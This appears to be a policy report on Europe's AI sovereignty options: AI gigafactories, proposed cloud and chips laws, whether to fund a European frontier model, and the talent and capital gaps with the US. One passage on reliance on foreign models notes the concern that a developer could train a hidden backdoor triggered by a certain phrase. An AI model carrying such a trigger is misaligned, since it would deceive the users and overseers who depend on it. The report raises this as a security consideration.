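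Local opposition can also slow projects down. Alexandre (2026) reported in *La gigafactoria d'IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l'electricitat de 180.000 llars* that the planned site at Móra la Nova would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes, and that environmental groups and a trade union have formed a campaign to stop it. The problem isn't unique to Europe. Both SpaceX campuses face public votes on 9 December, and the Arizona one still needs a county permit.

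The most serious handicap is that Europe's own rules scatter the chips. Training a very large model works best when all the chips are close together, because they constantly exchange results. A single site with the scheme's entire 600,000 H100 equivalents would be useful for such training. Under the present rules, a large project needs only 100,000, and it can spread them over several countries as long as one site has 75,000. The Nordic-Baltic bid, for example, would operate in four countries.

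The reason is political, since the scheme depends on national money and each government's obligation covers only the site on its own territory. EuroHPC expects the projects to reach at least seven member states (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). A single large site would be better for training, but 26 governments would have to pay for a data centre in another country.

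Public users may not get the full capacity of even one site. They share it with commercial customers, and the operator only has to make its best effort to reserve a large undivided block of chips for an exceptionally big training run. Smaller jobs, such as adapting existing models, running them for many users and doing academic research, work well on separate sites, so the gigafactories are better suited to these than to building a frontier model.

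### Who will use the compute?

If public buyers receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, they will get at most about a third of each site's capacity. The consortia will have to sell the rest, and it is not clear who will buy it. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported that legislators and experts were asking which companies would use the sites. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the plan was about "sovereign compute" and not just raw computing power, which explains why Europe might want the capacity but doesn't identify who will rent it. The 76 early proposals came from companies that wanted to build data centres, so they are not evidence of demand from customers. Mistral, the most obvious European customer, trained its latest large model in its own data centres.

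The tender addresses this by admitting foreign companies, including firms from the US, the UK, Japan and India, as Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reported. More controversially, American cloud companies can become anchor customers, which sign large, long-term contracts before a site opens.

The argument for letting them in is financial. Investors are more willing to pay for a data centre that already has a reliable tenant. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital-policy organisation Open Future, cites the Commission's own research for its proposed cloud law, which found that data-centre operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster. Without such tenants, some gigafactories might never get a loan.

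Open Future objects that the customers big enough to make the sites profitable will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It adds that building on this scale is a bet that European AI will develop in ways that need very large computing centres. The EU also risks supporting capacity that would have come to Europe anyway. On one day in November 2025, Microsoft and Google together committed more than €14 billion to data centres in Portugal and Germany, according to the trade magazine Mobile Europe. That is more than the EU and its member states hope to spend on all seven gigafactories.

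To limit the damage, the tender requires that entities from EU member states control the company coordinating each consortium and that staff inside the EU run the core systems. The operator must screen all users, including the customers of American cloud companies, and foreign users who raise security concerns need approval from a public governance body. Bidders must also present a plan, with dates, for attracting more European customers. But the cloud services that an American anchor customer sells from its part of the site are exempt from the sovereignty rules, such as those on where data may go.

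Accepting American tenants is reasonable to get phase 1 built, because Europe gains no control over computing power if the gigafactories are never built. But most of the public money comes in phase 2. If American companies still rent most of a site at that point, the EU would be using its scarce funds to expand their business in Europe. The EU could address this by making phase 2 payments depend on the share of European users, although this would also make the investment riskier.

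### The proposed laws on cloud services and chips

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, would affect data centres well beyond the seven gigafactories. Its goal is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, or 17 to 25 per cent growth a year. Compute would grow faster than capacity, because each generation of chips does more work with the same electricity. But Europe's competitors buy the same chips or better ones, so its share of world compute would rise only if its capacity grew faster than theirs.

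The proposal would also establish levels of sovereignty for cloud services. Independence from foreign control is a matter of degree. For example, a service can keep all its data in the EU and still run on software that an American company controls, or belong to a parent company that must obey American courts. With agreed levels, a public authority could demand strong protection for defence or health data and accept less for a public website. If many authorities chose the higher levels, European cloud companies would gain customers, and it would be easier to fill the gigafactories without American tenants. However, authorities might pay more for less capable services.

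Chips Act 2.0 deals with the hardware itself. It would revise the 2023 Chips Act, which set a target of 20 per cent of world chip production by 2030. In July 2024 the Commission forecast that Europe would reach only 11.7 per cent, according to the European Court of Auditors' 2025 report on the EU's microchip strategy. Even reaching 20 per cent would not have made Europe independent in AI, because the target covered all kinds of chips, including simple ones for cars and household appliances.

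Neither proposal is law yet. The Parliament and the Council must each adopt a position and then agree on a common text. The winners of the first gigafactory contracts will have to choose their sites, suppliers and customers before they know the final rules.

In the meantime, the gigafactories will use American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. EuroHPC funds European alternatives, including DARE, a €240 million project that started in 2025 to design processors for supercomputers and AI. But DARE's budget is less than 1 per cent of what the gigafactories would cost, and the gigafactory tender only encourages bidders to consider European chips by phase 2. Its software terms are stricter, with each site expected to run a set of European-controlled programs within four years of opening. A gigafactory would therefore give Europe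 control over who uses the machines and under which law, but Europe would still depend on the US government for the supply of new machines.

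## Should Europe and its partners build their own frontier model?

Catching up with the leading American developers would cost Europe about €800 billion over three years, according to the most recent estimate. Nobody has offered anything close to that. So far, the EU has held a contest for supercomputer time and announced a non-profit laboratory, which did not launch on schedule. A much smaller effort could give Europe a model to fall back on if it lost access to American ones, but it would probably earn little. Chinese open-weight models are currently a stronger fallback.

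### Four ways to organise it

The oldest idea is a public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund together. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, point out that earlier proposals dealt only with the use of AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that published their article, wants a full frontier developer. Its *CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory with an entrepreneurial director, computing power on the scale of the leading companies, and several parallel research programmes, all meant to make AI trustworthy. CFG put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of what Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, spends in seven years.

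Running several programmes is a hedge in case today's methods stop improving, but it divides the available chips. If four programmes shared the compute equally, and frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, each would be about ten months further behind the frontier than a single programme with all the compute. Governments would own the resulting model and would still have to agree on who may use it. If the laboratory published its weights, as CERN publishes its results, China and Russia would get them at the same time as Europe. If it kept them secret, every government would lobby for its own companies to get access.

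Backing Mistral would be quicker, because the company already has a team, customers and models. Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* proposes a joint fund through which European countries would invest in a 5-gigawatt data centre by 2030 and gain a stake in the company's success. At the gigafactory price of €30–38 billion per gigawatt, the data centre would cost €150–190 billion. Mistral itself plans up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* also announces a coalition to secure long-term computing capacity in Europe.

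Mistral would own the model and set the terms of use, although it currently lets anyone download its newest one (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). *造，还是投降？* ("Build, or surrender?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the company's value at €21 billion. If governments bought €35 billion of new shares at that valuation, they would own 62.5 per cent of the company (35 ÷ 56), which amounts to nationalising it. They could instead lend the money or pay for computing time in advance, but then they would carry much of the risk without control. Other member states would also ask why they should pay for a French company.

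In February 2026 the EU launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes as a competition to fund one project. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, the model must have at least 400 billion parameters and open weights, a private company must lead the project, and the participating companies must be under EU control. The European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA and expects its model to perform at the forefront of global AI.

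That is unlikely, because the prize is at most 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity, according to FCT, Portugal's research funding agency. Even if EuroHPC had five times the capacity of JUPITER, its strongest supercomputer, that share would equal about 3,000 H100 chips. Mistral used more and newer chips for Large 4, which still trails several Chinese models. Model size is also a poor target, because a large model can perform badly if its developers lack good data or enough training time.

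A different kind of contest would fund several teams and drop the weakest after each round, testing rival methods before most of the money was spent. The Grand Challenge chose among proposals, so the Commission learned little about which team could train the best model.

The last design is a consortium with other democracies. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025) argue that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", roughly the middle powers, can produce frontier models and that its members need them to protect their sovereignty and security. CFG names the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as partners for the EU. If members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the EU would still cover more than half the cost.

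A consortium would probably take the longest to set up, because each parliament would have to approve its share and the members would need common rules on security checks, exports and who gets computing time when it is short. In return, it could offer members a strong guarantee of access. Model weights are easy to copy, so every member could keep a full set on its own territory and go on using the model if another government left or turned hostile, though each copy would be another target for thieves.

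### An initiative that missed its launch

The European Frontier AI Initiative is the Commission's main effort to build frontier AI. In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission promised to make it the world's best-funded non-profit in the field and to launch it in the first quarter of 2026.

CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes a mix of the public laboratory and the consortium. Governments, companies and philanthropies would fund it, and partners from outside the EU could join. The gigafactories would supply the computing power. Because the initiative would not have to sell anything, its researchers could spend years on methods that commercial developers neglect, such as making models more reliable. Once a project was ready for private investors, the initiative would hand it over to them.

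CFG liked the plan but warned that it needed a narrower mission, strong protection against spies and a way to make decisions without requiring consensus. It also warned against delay because the cost of developing a frontier model was rising 3.5-fold every year.

By the end of March 2026, there was still no new organisation. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues that follows real events up to June 2026 and invented ones afterwards, attributes this to a lack of money and agreement. Some advisers thought today's language models were a dead end and wanted a new approach, while others wanted to specialise in science or industry. France had heavy debts, Germany was paying for rearmament, and the next EU budget was two years away. Governments hesitated to fund the initiative before it had excellent researchers, but it couldn't hire them without money.

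Meanwhile, the AI Office sought more advice by inviting developers, investors, researchers and other experts to apply for a forum, which first met on 23 April 2026. According to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, the participants met under the Chatham House Rule, so they may not reveal who said what. This lets people speak frankly, but outsiders can't tell which recommendations came from companies that would benefit from them.

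The findings, which the European Commission published in July, give little support to a large public laboratory. The experts said that private investment drives frontier development, and that Europe should first remove the obstacles to it. They called computing power and energy the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, clearer copyright and data-protection rules for training data, and better ways to attract and keep researchers. Only some also recommended selective public investment in risky projects, within or outside the current approach to AI.

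They were also interested in bargaining power. Europe's market, industry and regulatory strength could help it get access to foreign models, and partners with similar problems could add to that leverage. The findings are not the Commission's official position, and in July the AI Office still had to prioritise the recommendations. A European Commission research call for 2027 will contribute some money to the initiative. It covers useful topics, such as protecting models against manipulation and making them easier to interpret, but the research will not produce a frontier model.

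### What €800 billion means

In a strategy published in September 2026, Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues estimated that a serious attempt to catch up would cost roughly €800 billion for the first three years, according to the Czech newsletter article *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026). They also called a half-hearted attempt probably the worst path.

The sum equals €267 billion a year, about 1.4 per cent of the EU's economic output and more than the EU's entire annual budget. The estimate is still plausible. Juijn and colleagues note that the EU hopes to attract €200 billion for AI data centres by 2036, a quarter of what the largest American cloud companies are spending in 2026 alone. Those companies are therefore spending as much in one year as the European project would in three. If all the money went into data centres at gigafactory prices, it would buy 21–27 gigawatts of capacity.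 No single training run needs that much, so the estimate probably also covers serving customers and training several generations of models.

The strategy's estimate is 23 times CFG's estimate of €35 billion for a public laboratory, which was made roughly two years earlier. Rising costs could explain much of the difference. If the cost of the whole project grew 3.5 times each year, as training costs do, €35 billion would become about €430 billion after two years. The rest may reflect different goals, because CFG's estimate was for a research institution and the strategy's was for a rival to the biggest companies.

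If compute rises in line with spending, the method used above to turn compute into months gives a rough estimate that a project with €400 billion, half the full amount, would be only three to five months behind a fully funded one. A €35 billion project would be 14 to 23 months behind. Mistral is only about a year behind the American frontier, with far less money. By June 2026 it had raised €1.7 billion in one round and €830 million in another, according to Juijn and colleagues, while OpenAI raised $122 billion (€106 billion) in a single round. A new laboratory on CFG's budget could easily spend €35 billion and end up no closer to the frontier than Mistral is now.

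Supporters of joint projects point to Europe's past successes. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* mentions CERN and Airbus, and the satellite navigation system Galileo is another obvious example. All three cost far less than building a frontier model would.

| Project | Approximate cost | Time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| European frontier project | €800 billion | first three years | €267 billion |
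| Airbus A380 airliner | €12–25 billion | seven years to first delivery | €2–4 billion |
| Galileo | €10 billion | about 15 years to first services | under €1 billion |
| CERN | no fixed total | since 1954 | about €1.3 billion |

€800 billion would fund CERN at its present budget for about 600 years. CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades, and that scientists will come to use it if nothing similar exists elsewhere. But CERN has no commercial rival. Its largest particle collider took 14 years from approval to first operation, and its discoveries were still valuable when they came. An AI model that arrives even two years late is obsolete. CERN also doesn't have to outbid American companies for staff or keep its results secret from China.

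Airbus is a better comparison for a project meant to make money. European governments lent the company part of the cost of new aircraft, which it repaid from sales, and it eventually caught up with Boeing. It had time because an airliner sells for decades, whereas a frontier model may lead for only a few months. Airbus could also satisfy the governments funding it by building wings in one country and fuselages in another, but training works best with all the chips in one place.

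Galileo comes closest in motive, because Europe built it when the United States controlled GPS and could restrict it in a crisis. The EU expected private companies to pay for much of the system, but the negotiations collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers covered the cost. Any AI project that counts on private money could face the same problem. A frontier model would also be harder to keep useful than Galileo. A navigation system about as good as GPS remains useful for many years if its operator replaces old satellites, but a model as good as today's best would need a successor within months, and each successor has so far cost more than the last.

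The spending also wouldn't lengthen the democracies' lead over China unless the European model overtook the American ones. If it only matched them, more countries would share the existing lead. If its weights were also open, as the Grand Challenge requires, Chinese and Russian developers could download it, which would end that lead.

### The case for using AI instead

Ursula von der Leyen has moved away from the race to build frontier AI. In February 2025 she told a summit in Paris that "global leadership is still up for grabs", and the Commission wanted gigafactories to develop the most complex AI models, as Fortune (2025) reported. In her State of the Union speech in September 2026, she said Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing frontier technology itself, according to Huxiu.

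The Tony Blair Institute describes the decision as a choice between joining an expensive race to train the best models and competing by using AI widely. The World Economic Forum's *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* argues for wide use because applications built for particular industries can bring returns quickly and are easier to check than large general models. A factory may get more from a model trained on its own tables of measurements than from a chatbot. Huxiu cites a figure showing that only 20 per cent of EU companies used AI in 2025, which leaves plenty of room for growth.

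Caudron goes further. He thinks Europe can't win the frontier race, which others designed, and should organise a different race, to make the best use of AI in the economy and society. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, which is extremely fast, but a city that wants better transport needs buses, bicycles and small electric cars. He argues that last year's best model impressed its users and can still do most of their work.

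Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a plan along these lines on 30 November. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists its six priority sectors: health, transport, agriculture and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Snabe proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. He wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

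However, one of the plan's ten initiatives is to develop "globally competitive capabilities" in AI models, as The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) reports, and another is to raise Europe's share of world compute to 15 per cent. Reaching that share would cost at least €200 billion at gigafactory prices. The blueprint is not binding, and the public can comment on it until 22 January 2027. It leaves open whether Europe should pay for a frontier model or for enough data centres to run models built by others.

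European companies also disagree, largely in line with their interests. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, which buys its models, considers a competitive European frontier developer unrealistic and sees Europe's chance in applications. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) contrasts him with Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the model maker Mistral, who published an essay called "Build or surrender" in October. Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL, which also makes its own models, agrees with Mensch. In *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Kutylowski says, "We need our own models," and Mensch warns that Europe would otherwise get the "leftovers".

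*Europe 2031* is the best-known warning about relying on others, but it is just as critical of building badly. In the scenario, France and Germany announce in September 2026 that Europe will build its own frontier AI. They give the Frontier AI Initiative €2 billion and propose that critical public services use only European cloud and AI software by 2032. The leading European developer then stays about 18 months behind the Americans. An 18-month gap was one generation of models in 2023, but by 2028 progress is so fast that it is many generations.

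The scenario is fiction from the summer of 2026 onwards, and its first big prediction did not match what von der Leyen said that September, when she argued for using AI. It is useful for the mechanisms it describes, which readers can compare with real evidence. Two of its writers, Philip Fox and Michiel Bakker, also contributed to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which priced the frontier project at €800 billion, so the agreement between the two documents is weak confirmation of either.

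### Who keeps the profits?

Mensch's economic argument starts with the more than €260 billion a year that European companies pay American cloud and software firms, according to Huxiu's account of his essay. He expects AI to make this worse. Nobody owns the open technical standards that the internet runs on, but a model's owner can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it. Companies that feed their industrial data into foreign models may also give away much of its value.

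So far, the money from models has gone to America. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $4 billion to $100 billion in two years, and European developers earn less than 2 per cent of that, according to Nič.

But Europe wouldn't necessarily earn much by building its own model. Nič also reports that the market pays a hundred times more for access to American frontier models than for a European model that follows closely behind. That is a strong argument against a partly funded project. Even a very capable model that is a few months behind has to compete with open-weight models that are free to download. According to Huxiu, one customer recently replaced Mistral's model with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs.

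A fully funded project would need enormous sales to keep replacing its equipment. If most of the €800 billion went into equipment that lasts five years, replacing it would cost around €160 billion a year, nearly twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (€87 billion). Their revenue grew 25-fold in two years and could soon reach that level, but Europe would have to win a large share of it from companies that already have the customers.

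Users can profit from AI without owning the model. If a factory saves €1 million a year with an AI service that costs €50,000, it keeps 95 per cent of the gain. The price stays low as long as several developers offer similar models. If one company used AI to speed up its own research and left the others far behind, it could charge much closer to the full €1 million. The plan to profit from using AI therefore depends on several developers remaining competitive at the frontier. Three American companies currently lead, with several Chinese ones close behind.

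### What if access ends?

For 18 days in June 2026, European banks, hospitals and public authorities could not use Anthropic's two strongest models. Mensch wants Europe to have its own frontier model as a reserve for such cases. The value of that reserve depends on the alternatives. Today a European company that lost access to its American model could install a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. The best of these score higher than Mistral Large 4, so on performance alone Mistral Large 4 adds nothing to Europe's fallback options.

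A European model would be useful to those who can't risk a Chinese one. A defence ministry, for instance, might worry that the developer had trained the model to behave differently when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Such a flaw is hard to find from the weights alone, so a ministry could trust a European model more if it could inspect how the developer trained it. A European developer also keeps together a team that can train the next model. Mensch argues that researchers and new companies gather around frontier laboratories, so Europe would lose more than the models themselves if the laboratories closed.

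A European model would still need American chips. But if the US government blocked chip sales, the machines already in Europe would keep working for years, whereas an American company can switch off an online service within hours.

Caudron turns the dependence argument against *Europe 2031*, which calls for Europe to attract far more data centres. He says each new data centre that contains American chips and runs American models ties Europe more closely to the United States. American companies must obey American law wherever their servers are, so he thinks their promises of access are worthless. "Worthless" is too strong, since a promise can have some value if breaking it would hurt the company that made it, but his argument is a fair objection to counting every data centre in Europe as European capacity.

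He is less convincing when he says that no superpower could use AI for military or economic domination without bringing down the world order. A government doesn't have to dominate anyone to cause serious harm. The June restriction lasted less than three weeks and was not directed at Europe, according to Nič, yet European authorities lost a tool they needed to prepare for advanced cyberattacks.

### Are open-weight models good enough?

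Weaker models are good enough for many tasks. A translation is good enough when readers understand it correctly, and a better model elsewhere doesn't make it worse. The same is true of sorting invoices or summarising meetings. Caudron is right that, for this kind of work, a gap between two models need not make much difference to their usefulness.

Security is different because how good a model needs to be depends on what the opponent has. A hospital that searched its software for weaknesses with Kimi K3, which did far worse than the best American models in cybersecurity tests, could miss some that an attacker with a better model would find. The same is true of military planning, and of drug research when the first company to patent a drug takes most of the profit. The AI Office's experts called weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier models, and that description fits these competitive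 uses best.

*Europe 2031* shows how a well-meant policy could make this worse. In its fictional scenario, a Chinese company releases a model with strong hacking abilities in June 2027, and criminals use it to lock universities, hospitals and regional governments out of their systems. The public bodies that had bought only European AI have the weakest defences and pay the ransoms, while those that kept an American contract do better. Any rule that forces hospitals to use a weaker model for cyberdefence would carry this risk.

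The supply of open-weight models could also end. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing both restrict the release of frontier weights soon after the attacks. China is considering limits on access to its own models, according to Nič, which makes this part of the scenario more plausible. Europe could keep using the copies it had, but one year after a ban the best of them would be about 16 months behind, given the present lag of about four months.

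This risk is the best reason to keep at least one European developer in business, and doing so doesn't require €800 billion. To improve on the last available open model after such a ban, the developer would need an experienced team and access to a large cluster of chips at short notice. Mistral has the team, and a single medium-sized gigafactory would, when complete, have several times the computing power that Mistral used for Large 4. The EU could write the second-phase contracts so that it has the right to take over most of the gigafactory in an emergency.

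The timing is difficult because that phase depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, which governments are negotiating now. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European entrepreneurs and scientists, warns heads of government that "what is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035".

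## What would keep researchers, companies and capital in Europe?

Europe has roughly as many AI specialists as the United States, but few companies that can pay them to build frontier models. Research grants and easier visas mainly help universities, while developers need very large investments. OpenAI's funding round in early 2026 was 62 times as large as the biggest one Mistral had completed by then. EU rules add costs, but they explain less of the gap between European and American developers than the lack of investment does.

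### Where AI researchers work and what they earn

Papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main annual conferences, provide the steadiest record of where leading researchers work. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 conference. Europe keeps 60 per cent of the researchers who took their first degree there, compared with 89 per cent for the United States, 77 for South Korea and 69 for China, which kept 57 per cent in 2022. "Europe" here includes Britain and Switzerland, so the EU's own figure could be different.

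Part of the difficulty in keeping researchers in Europe is the kind of jobs available. Prosus' *The talent paradox*, a slide deck from a technology investor, counts about 325,000 AI specialists in Europe and the same number in the US. The seven American technology giants employ 21 per cent of those in the US and 4 per cent of those in Europe, or about 68,000 people against 13,000. The largest European-owned employers are consultancies and industrial groups, which mostly apply AI to existing businesses. These headcounts are rough. Euronews' *The AI brain drain* (2026) cites another count in which Europe has 30 per cent more AI talent per head than the US, which is inconsistent with equal totals because Europe has more people. Euronews also reports a net outflow of senior staff.

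More AI professionals may now be moving from the US to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years, according to Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which is based on the public career profiles of 1.6 million of them. But some of the growth in the same data is hard to believe. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers rose in one year by 65 per cent in Germany, 87 per cent in the Netherlands and 117 per cent in Italy. Countries can't train or bring in people that fast, so many of these people probably just gave their existing jobs an AI title. Interface also sorted the profiles with a language model that was right only 80 per cent of the time in a test.

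The consultancy BCG found a different trend in *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025), with the US share of internationally mobile talent rising by 2.4 percentage points and Germany's share of AI talent slipping. Both findings can be true, because Europe could gain people from the US while the US gained more from India. Cross-border moves also fell in 2025, by 12 per cent for AI specialists and 19 per cent for researchers, according to BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026).

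Frontier AI developers pay far more than is usual in Europe. AlgeriaTech's *The AI Premium Is Real*, which draws partly on employees' self-reported figures, puts median annual pay, including shares, at more than $860,000 at OpenAI and $472,000 at Anthropic. The pay-data company Ravio gives a median of £77,700, or about $100,000, for a mid-level AI engineer in Britain. These figures aren't directly comparable, but the median American software professional earns only $131,450, according to Interface. So the biggest pay gap is between a few frontier developers and everyone else, on both continents.

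Much of OpenAI's pay comes as shares, which are valuable because investors expect so much of the company. A European developer can't match that pay without investors who value it as highly.

### Grants, visas and government salaries

RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is the Commission's scheme to help scientists use AI. In October 2026 it opened an online hub where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise (EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026)). Companies including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind have promised in-kind contributions, which can be models, computing time or training (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026)).

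The RAISE scheme starts with €107 million, according to Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle : l’Europe lance RAISE pour ne pas décrocher en science* (2026). At OpenAI's median pay, that would employ about 140 people for a year. The article also mentions more than €3 billion a year by 2028, but that is probably not RAISE's own budget, because it matches the Commission's target for all AI spending in its research programme. RAISE could make European universities better places for chemists who use AI, but it does little for engineers who want to train frontier models.

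Much more money could come from the EU's next budget. Horizon Europe, the current research programme, has about €14.8 billion across 2026 and 2027, after the Commission added €500 million in September (The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda to SMEs* (2026)). The Commission wants to nearly double the programme and add a Competitiveness Fund to support companies in strategic technologies, but budget talks continue and neither is certain. In November's open letter, entrepreneurs and scientists also asked for a dedicated AI budget (IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026)). Without one, AI would have to compete with every other field for the new money.

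In 2025 the Commission announced Choose Europe, a campaign to recruit scientists in all fields, with €500 million in funding. It has now added €700 million for grants from the European Research Council. EconoTimes' *EU announces €700 million for research council grants* reports that applications for the council's starting grants have risen by 60 per cent. That shows interest, but not that more researchers have come to Europe. If the number of grants stayed the same, the increase would cut each applicant's chance of success by more than a third.

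Visas matter because Europe would gain much more from recruiting well in Asia than from bringing home every European at the leading American laboratories. In technical AI jobs at those laboratories, 85 per cent of foreign nationals come from China or India, according to Fortune (2025). Hiring from China does, however, require security checks.

On 2 December 2026 the Commission proposed the European Research Area Act. According to the European Commission's *ERA ACT*, the package would simplify visas for non-EU researchers and make it easier to have a doctorate recognised in another country. The visa changes cover only researchers selected for certain EU-funded programmes, so they wouldn't help Mistral hire an engineer from Bangalore. EU-LIFE, an association of research institutes, notes in *ERA Act proposal* (2026) that the proposal also lacks binding targets for national research spending.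 A trade agreement with India, concluded in January 2026, could do more for companies because it comes with a framework for Indian professionals to work in the EU, including in IT and research.

Higher pay in government would be the cheapest remedy. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends salaries close to those in industry and much faster hiring. UK AISI recruited people from OpenAI and DeepMind within months, while salary limits and slow procedures left the EU's AI Office with mostly junior staff. A hundred experts at €300,000 each would cost €30 million a year. They could tell governments how far behind Europe is and whether a supplier's claims are true, but they would not build a European model. The main difficulties are conflicts of interest and security clearances, which can take 6 to 18 months.

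CFG gives a Dutch example of what happens without such people. The government's scientific council spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI. It came out three weeks before ChatGPT and didn't mention large language models.

### Why the large funding rounds happen in America

European start-ups can usually raise their first few million euros at home, but capital is scarce there once they have a product and need hundreds of millions to grow. About 30 per cent of European start-ups worth more than $1 billion moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States.

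The difference in funding has become large. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. The last row uses the gigafactory price of €30–38 billion per gigawatt.

| | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | €1.7 billion | €106 billion |
| Company's value after the round | €11.7 billion | €741 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 14.5% | 14.3% |
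| Data-centre capacity the money could buy | 45–57 megawatts | 2.8–3.5 gigawatts |

Mistral and OpenAI each sold a stake of about one seventh, so Mistral's owners were as willing as OpenAI's to give up shares. OpenAI raised 62 times as much because investors valued it 63 times as highly.

The gap in value between OpenAI and Mistral is partly justified, since OpenAI has far more revenue and better models. But OpenAI got them partly by raising more money earlier. Mistral also relied heavily on one industrial company, ASML, for €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion it raised.

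Pension funds are the main investors missing from European venture capital. CFG reports that EU pension assets equal 32 per cent of GDP, against 142 per cent in the US, and that EU funds put 0.018 per cent of their assets into venture capital, against 1.9 per cent for American funds. In an economy of €18 trillion, pension funds would hold about €1 billion in venture capital at the European rates and €486 billion at the American ones. The low share invested matters more than the small size of the funds. If EU funds kept their present assets but invested the same share in venture capital as American funds, they would hold about €109 billion in it.

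### Moving European savings into European companies

The EU is spending money on the problem and also trying to change the law. These were the main measures by late 2026:

| Measure | Status | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Scaleup Europe Fund | investing since summer 2026 | up to €5 billion |
| European Investment Bank scale-up initiative | first decisions due soon | about €2 billion from seven states, plus investors' intentions of over €8 billion |
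| Savings and Investments Union | a programme of separate laws, incomplete | none of its own |
| EU Inc. | planned, not yet usable in September | none |

The Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT, invests €30 million to €300 million in each company (Zamfir, 2026, *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene*). Its backers include Denmark's state investment fund, which committed €200 million (Didymus, 2026, *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*). In August it co-led a €1 billion round for the Finnish satellite company ICEYE (EQT, 2026), and by December it had invested in nine companies. The fund is useful for companies of that size, but its largest possible investment would have covered 18 per cent of Mistral's round and 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's.

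The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, invests in private venture funds, which then choose the companies. Its initiative is smaller than it sounds because only the seven governments have made commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). The 14 institutional investors have only said they intend to invest, and their money would go to Europe's innovation sector in general.

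The Savings and Investments Union could matter more than either fund, because European households hold €11.5 trillion in cash and deposits, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025). One per cent of that would pay for a funding round as large as OpenAI's. The union would let savings cross borders easily by aligning insolvency law, financial supervision and market rules. CFG rates it as very urgent but politically hard, since each government would have to give up rules that its own banks and courts are used to. Drawing investment from pensions would be harder still, because many member states pay them out of current workers' contributions, which leaves little capital to invest, and the EU can't order a country to change this.

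EU Inc. would be an optional company form with the same rules in every member state and online registration within 48 hours. It would also cover investment terms and stock options, making it easier to pay staff in shares across Europe. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026*, published in September 2026, still described EU Inc. in the future tense.

The new company form would remove only some of the barriers between national markets. The Commission cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that these barriers are equivalent to a 110 per cent tariff on services. A company selling medical AI would still face 27 sets of rules on health data, even if it used the new form.

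### How much do EU rules slow developers?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts different duties on developers of general-purpose models and developers of applications. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. These duties apply to anyone who sells in the EU, and Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the same voluntary code on how to meet them. If Mistral needed 50 compliance specialists at €200,000 a year each, they would cost €10 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of what it raised in its 2025 funding round.

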